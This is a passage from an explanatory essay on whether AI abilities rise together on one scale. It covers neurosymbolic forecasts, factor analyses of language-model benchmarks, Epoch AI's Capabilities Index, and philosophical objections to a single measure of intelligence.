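Cox, Gil and Green, and Hochreiter expected broad AI to come from combining neural networks with symbolic methods. GPT-3 and Gato could each do many kinds of task with a single neural network, so breadth did not require this combination. Sublime describes how AlphaGo combined a neural network with a search through a tree of possible moves in 2016, but AlphaGo only played Go, so the combination was not sufficient for breadth either.

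Symbolic programs still have important uses in current AI. They check answers during training, as when Cheng and colleagues rewarded a model's code according to how many of ten tests it passed. An agent can also write and run scripts for calculations while it works, as the physics agents did. Programs can check finished work too. OpenAI released many of its October proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify them. This resembles the remedy Rossi described, in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks it.

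It is harder to measure how much the agents depend on such programs. Chandra and colleagues blocked web searches in one version of their test but let the agents run code in both, so the results do not show how many problems GPT-6 Astra could have solved without running code. OpenAI's account of the unit distance proof mentions no proof checker, and mathematicians verified the argument, so at least one major result seems not to have needed a checker.

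Agents also divide the work differently from the hybrids Cox had in mind. In those hybrids, the neural network turned a photograph into a list of objects and a symbolic program did the reasoning. In an agent, the neural network does much of the reasoning, decides when a program would help, and often writes that program. The programs make the agent's calculations more reliable, but its range of abilities does not come from them. The forecast was wrong about how AI would become broad, though its supporters were right that symbolic programs would help make its reasoning exact and easier to check.

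## Whether AI abilities rise together on one scale

Whether narrow and general AI share a scale is a separate question from whether they share a path or a mechanism. A single scale for many different tasks is most useful if abilities rise together, so that a model better at mathematics is usually also better at programming and translation. If abilities vary independently, a single score is only an average, and a user can learn little from it about any particular task.

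### How factor analysis works

Correlations measure how closely the scores on two tests go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, knowing a model's score on one test is enough to work out its score on the other. At 0, knowing one score doesn't help predict the other. Two related methods, principal component analysis and factor analysis, summarize the correlations among many tests with a few dimensions.

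Suppose researchers give four tests to a large group of models, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6. They first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely scores spread. The total variance of the four tests is then 4.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this variance as possible, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of ½. To find the variance of the sum, the researchers add the variances of the four tests to the correlations of the 12 ordered pairs (test 1 with test 2, test 2 with test 1, and so on), then multiply by the square of the weight:

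variance of the first component = (½)² × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.6) = ¼ × 11.2 = 2.8

share of the total variance = 2.8 ÷ 4 = 70%

The other three components account for 10% each. If the tests were uncorrelated, every component would account for 25%.

For n tests with the same correlation r between every pair, the first component's share is (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n. If r is 0.6, the share is 70% with four tests and 61% with 40, so a high percentage from a few tests partly reflects how few there are.

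Factor analysis separates the variance a test shares with the other tests from the variance specific to that test, which can come from things like confusing instructions. In the example, a single general factor would account for 60% of the variance, and the remaining 40% would be specific to individual tests. Principal component analysis does not separate the two, so it gives a higher figure of 70% for the same scores.

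### Studies of language models

Early studies disagreed about how many dimensions are needed to describe language models' abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns used a much larger sample of models and 19 kinds of puzzle, such as spotting sarcasm or recognizing a shape from the code that draws it.

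| Study | Subjects | Tests | Average correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 0.73 | A general factor with 65.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models | 19 | 0.64 | One dominant factor or three sizable ones, depending on how the scores are scaled |
| Earlier studies of people, as summarized by Ilić and Gignac | People | Many | 0.45 to 0.50 | A general factor with 40% to 50% |

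All three studies found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the average correlations are higher than those for people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the correlations are higher partly because the tests of models are more reliable. Many have hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired or lose concentration. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still above the average for people.

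The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found don't rule out a general one. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modeling at 0.43. The correlation between reasoning and language modeling was too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, but a second statistical method grouped the tasks in much the same way.

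Ilić and Gignac had expected the abilities of language models to divide as human abilities do in the layered Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Chollet also used. They sorted their tests into reasoning, mathematical knowledge, knowledge of particular subjects, and reading and writing. The statistical model with these four groups failed, and they chose their final model after trying several alternatives. Their evidence for a general factor is therefore stronger than their evidence that AI abilities have the same structure as human ones.

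Kearns's results show how much can depend on the scale of the scores. With ordinary percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. Kearns then treated a model's size (its number of weights) as a separate influence on its abilities, and stretched the scores near the top and bottom of each test so that a rise from 90% to 95% counted for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. With both changes, no single factor dominated, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

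Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. However, a version with stretched scores and no separate treatment of size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. This suggests that the dominant factor broke up because of the stretching rather than the allowance for size. Neither way of scaling the scores is uniquely correct, so the number of "general" factors depends partly on the researchers' choices. The positive correlations are much more consistent across studies.

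### Why abilities might rise together

A general factor need not correspond to any single ability inside a model. Large supermarkets, for example, stock more kinds of bread, batteries and shampoo than small ones do. Across many shops, these numbers would correlate strongly, and a factor analysis would find a general factor, even though bread and batteries have nothing in common. The numbers would correlate because the shops differ mainly in floor space.

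The nearest equivalent of floor space for AI models is the computing power and data used to train them. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of weights and its score on the general factor, with the steepest gains below about ten billion weights. When Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, the first component's share would fall from about 66% to 51%.

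Size is only part of the explanation. Kearns predicted how the best models would do on each kind of puzzle, using either their size or the main components of their scores on the other 18 kinds. The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone and 1.47 with the components. Models of equal size must therefore differ in something that helps with many of these puzzles. This could be a common reasoning ability or better training data, since two models with the same number of weights may have learned from very different amounts of text.

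The dates of the models matter too. In the invented scores below, two models come from 2023 and two from 2026:

| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first model | 20 | 30 |
| 2023, second model | 30 | 20 |
| 2026, first model | 80 | 90 |
| 2026, second model | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models the correlation is 0.95, because the newer models are better at both. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 real tests, or benchmarks. But Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that correlations will be higher between benchmarks with results from many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A high correlation is good evidence that AI has improved across tasks, but weaker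 evidence that the best model for mathematics this month is also the best for writing.

Using similar tests also inflates the correlations. In Ilić and Gignac's study, three tests of factual knowledge had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with one another, so they were nearly the same test. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, a major part of broad intelligence tests for people, so Ilić and Gignac did not call their factor "artificial general intelligence". Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied, but the median correlation was still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category. Similarity therefore cannot explain most of the pattern, at least for the kinds of task that benchmarks cover.

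These studies contain only language models, which is their most serious gap for comparing narrow and general AI. Suppose the sample were instead a chess engine, a translation program, an X-ray reader and a weather model, each scoring 100 on its own test and 0 on the other three. Every pair of tests would then have a correlation of −0.33, so a high score on one test would be a sign of low scores on the others. AI as a whole looked more like this when most systems did one task. The general factor describes systems that developers built to do many things, and it may not apply to single-task systems.

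A general factor does not show that any model has reached general AI. The factor is calculated from correlations between test scores, which would stay the same if every model got exactly half as many answers right. Ilić and Gignac make the related point that a general factor appears among people at all levels of ability.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common dimension. On the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. On the "contingent" explanation, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

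The analysis found that one component captured about half of the variance in benchmark scores. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the second component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

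Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is limited because many models lacked scores on some tests. Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the models with the most similar scores, and these estimates may have exaggerated some patterns.

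Burnell and colleagues found another sign that abilities do not always rise together. Models that had received extra training to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modeling. The study compared different models, so the extra training may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a purely deep explanation does not easily account for a change that helps one ability and harms another.

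Experiments on transfer are better evidence, because researchers control what each model learns. Yang and colleagues found that training on each subject raised scores on all four tests, as the deep explanation predicts. But large gains in logic and puzzles required direct practice, as the contingent explanation predicts. Epoch AI also notes that early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialized systems on many language tasks at once. A mixture of the two explanations fits these results better than either alone.

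The proportions matter for forecasts. If progress is mostly deep, a developer can expect a model to improve at work that nobody trained it for. If it is mostly contingent, AI can keep improving at nearly everything, but only while developers can afford the data and computing power for each new area.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI relies on the common dimension in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges dozens of benchmarks into one scale. A simple average would not work, because models take different tests and the tests differ in difficulty. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, instead estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, much as chess websites give ratings to puzzles as well as players. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

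score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Here e is about 2.718, and the slope is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 150, a new one has a difficulty of 165, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model that scores 88% on the old benchmark and another that scores 27% on the new one would both have an estimated ability of 160. The two models can be compared without a shared test because other models' results on both benchmarks are used to estimate how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

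The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record. A model's score can change slightly because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale when new results arrive.

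In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the intervals. It makes the same objection to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A different curve could fit the same scores about equally well and stretch some parts of the scale. The models would mostly stay in the same order, so the index is better evidence that Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-5 than that this lead is 1.2 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

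The index also hides large differences between models on single tasks. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists a score of 14% for that model on a set of chess puzzles and 152 on the index. An OpenAI model from October 2025 scored 48% on the puzzles and 151 on the index.

This index can't rank Leela's chess network, which might do very well on the chess puzzles but can't take the three other tests it would need. Epoch AI warns that even a specialized model with enough results may score low despite being very capable in its own field. The index therefore ranks general-purpose models against one another and does not yet provide a shared scale for narrow and general AI.

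A high rank on the index also doesn't show how a model compares with people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee.

### The case against a single line

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argued that a single scale misrepresents intelligence, because intelligence combines many kinds of thinking that can each vary on their own. He asked how anyone would rank an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things. Kelly concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

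He also denied that people have general-purpose minds. In his view, human intelligence is a specific type that evolved to help one species survive. He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't outperform specialized machines at their own tasks. He noted that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

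Leela's large lead over Gemini at chess fits Kelly's rule about specialists, but the rule has exceptions. General language models overtook many specialized language programs because what the general models learned from one kind of text helped with others. When learning one task helps a lot with others, a broader system can outperform a specialized one at its own task. A trade-off is more likely when tasks compete for the same limited training, as code and mathematics did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

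*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) develops the case in more detail. It builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the assumption that AI will progress in a line from narrow AI to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. Schneider describes chatbots as "savant systems", which surpass people at some things and fall far below them at others. These systems are more general than a chess program, but they would have to lose some abilities and gain others to match a normal person. AI may therefore never go through a humanlike stage, so waiting for one before expecting superintelligence could be a mistake.

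Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this argument alone does not refute a linear scale. Hikers can take different paths to a summit, but all of them must pass three-quarters of its height. Likewise, an AI system could reach a human level overall with a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses. They go further in their own objection and deny that overall ability has a well-defined level.

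Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. The number of possible goals and environments is enormous. To turn a system's successes into one score, someone has to divide them into types and decide how much each counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think no one can do this without making arbitrary choices, and that for every scoring method another would be about as plausible and give a very different result. They consider even the obvious standard, human tasks, biased toward what one species happens to be good at.

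This is a strong argument against a uniquely correct scale, but it does not rule out every comparison. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher under any weighting. Even when each system wins at something, most reasonable weightings may produce the same ranking. Leela beats Gemini at chess, for example, but could score at most 1 out of 100 on a list of 100 equally weighted tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this kind of judgment themselves when they write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

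Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a single scale loses a great deal of information if abilities correlate weakly, and they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are largely separate. The average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 in studies of people counts against that view, at least for the abilities that standard tests measure. The correlations for language models are even higher. They can reply that benchmarks cover only a tiny, human-centered selection of possible goals, and no factor analysis can show how abilities outside that selection would correlate.

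They call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of abilities is unfamiliar and its mechanisms are unlike people's. Their main example is the image classifier that mislabels a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier has learned nothing real about objects, but later experiments found that classifiers were responding consistently to image features that people can't see. People are also misled by optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

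Neither a single bizarre mistake nor a high IQ test score is enough to establish whether an AI system has general intelligence. IQ tests are informative about people because the scores correlate with other abilities, but researchers would have to establish those correlations separately for AI. Repeated failures across many kinds of task would still count against generality, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it by the range of goals a system can achieve.

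They propose abandoning the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, because all intelligences are narrow in some ways and general in others, with no sharp break between the two. They treat generality as a matter of degree, but along many dimensions instead of one. This conflicts with both the single scale and Reese's view that narrow and general AI are two unrelated things.

### How a common factor can coexist with uneven abilities

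The two sides conflict less than their language suggests, because a strong common factor makes uneven profiles less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. In the example with four tests, the first component accounted for 70% of the variance, yet uneven profiles would be common. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 23% of the models that are one standard deviation (the typical distance of scores from their average) above average on one test would be below average on any other given test.

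The same correlations make the choice of weights less important than Chilson and Schwitzgebel fear. If one researcher counted the four tests equally and another counted the first test three times, their totals would have a correlation of 0.98. Even if one used only the first two tests and the other only the last two, the correlation would be 0.75. Many reasonable scales will therefore rank language models similarly on ordinary benchmarks, even though none is uniquely correct. But the ranking of the four specialist programs would depend entirely on the weights.

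Which side looks right also depends on which models are compared. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, a gap large enough that the newer model should be better at most things. Between leading models of the same period, the gaps are smaller and the order changes with the subject. Epoch AI also calculates indexes for individual domains. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering, 164 to 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came first on their benchmark of professional work, which covers 11 fields from chip design to law, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

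Some differences between leading models are much larger. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

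Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 59% of the remaining 40 and the second on 4%, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about two. A doctor or lawyer could rely on the second far more safely, even though both models have the same score for correct answers.

These rates depend on more than ability. A developer can train a model to decline questions more often, and a model that declined every question would never give a wrong answer. But a useful model has to answer the questions it can get right and decline the others, and good general scores clearly don't guarantee that. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Whether or not the model is AGI, "jagged" fits the evidence, since even the models that lead overall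 have weaknesses that a single score doesn't show.
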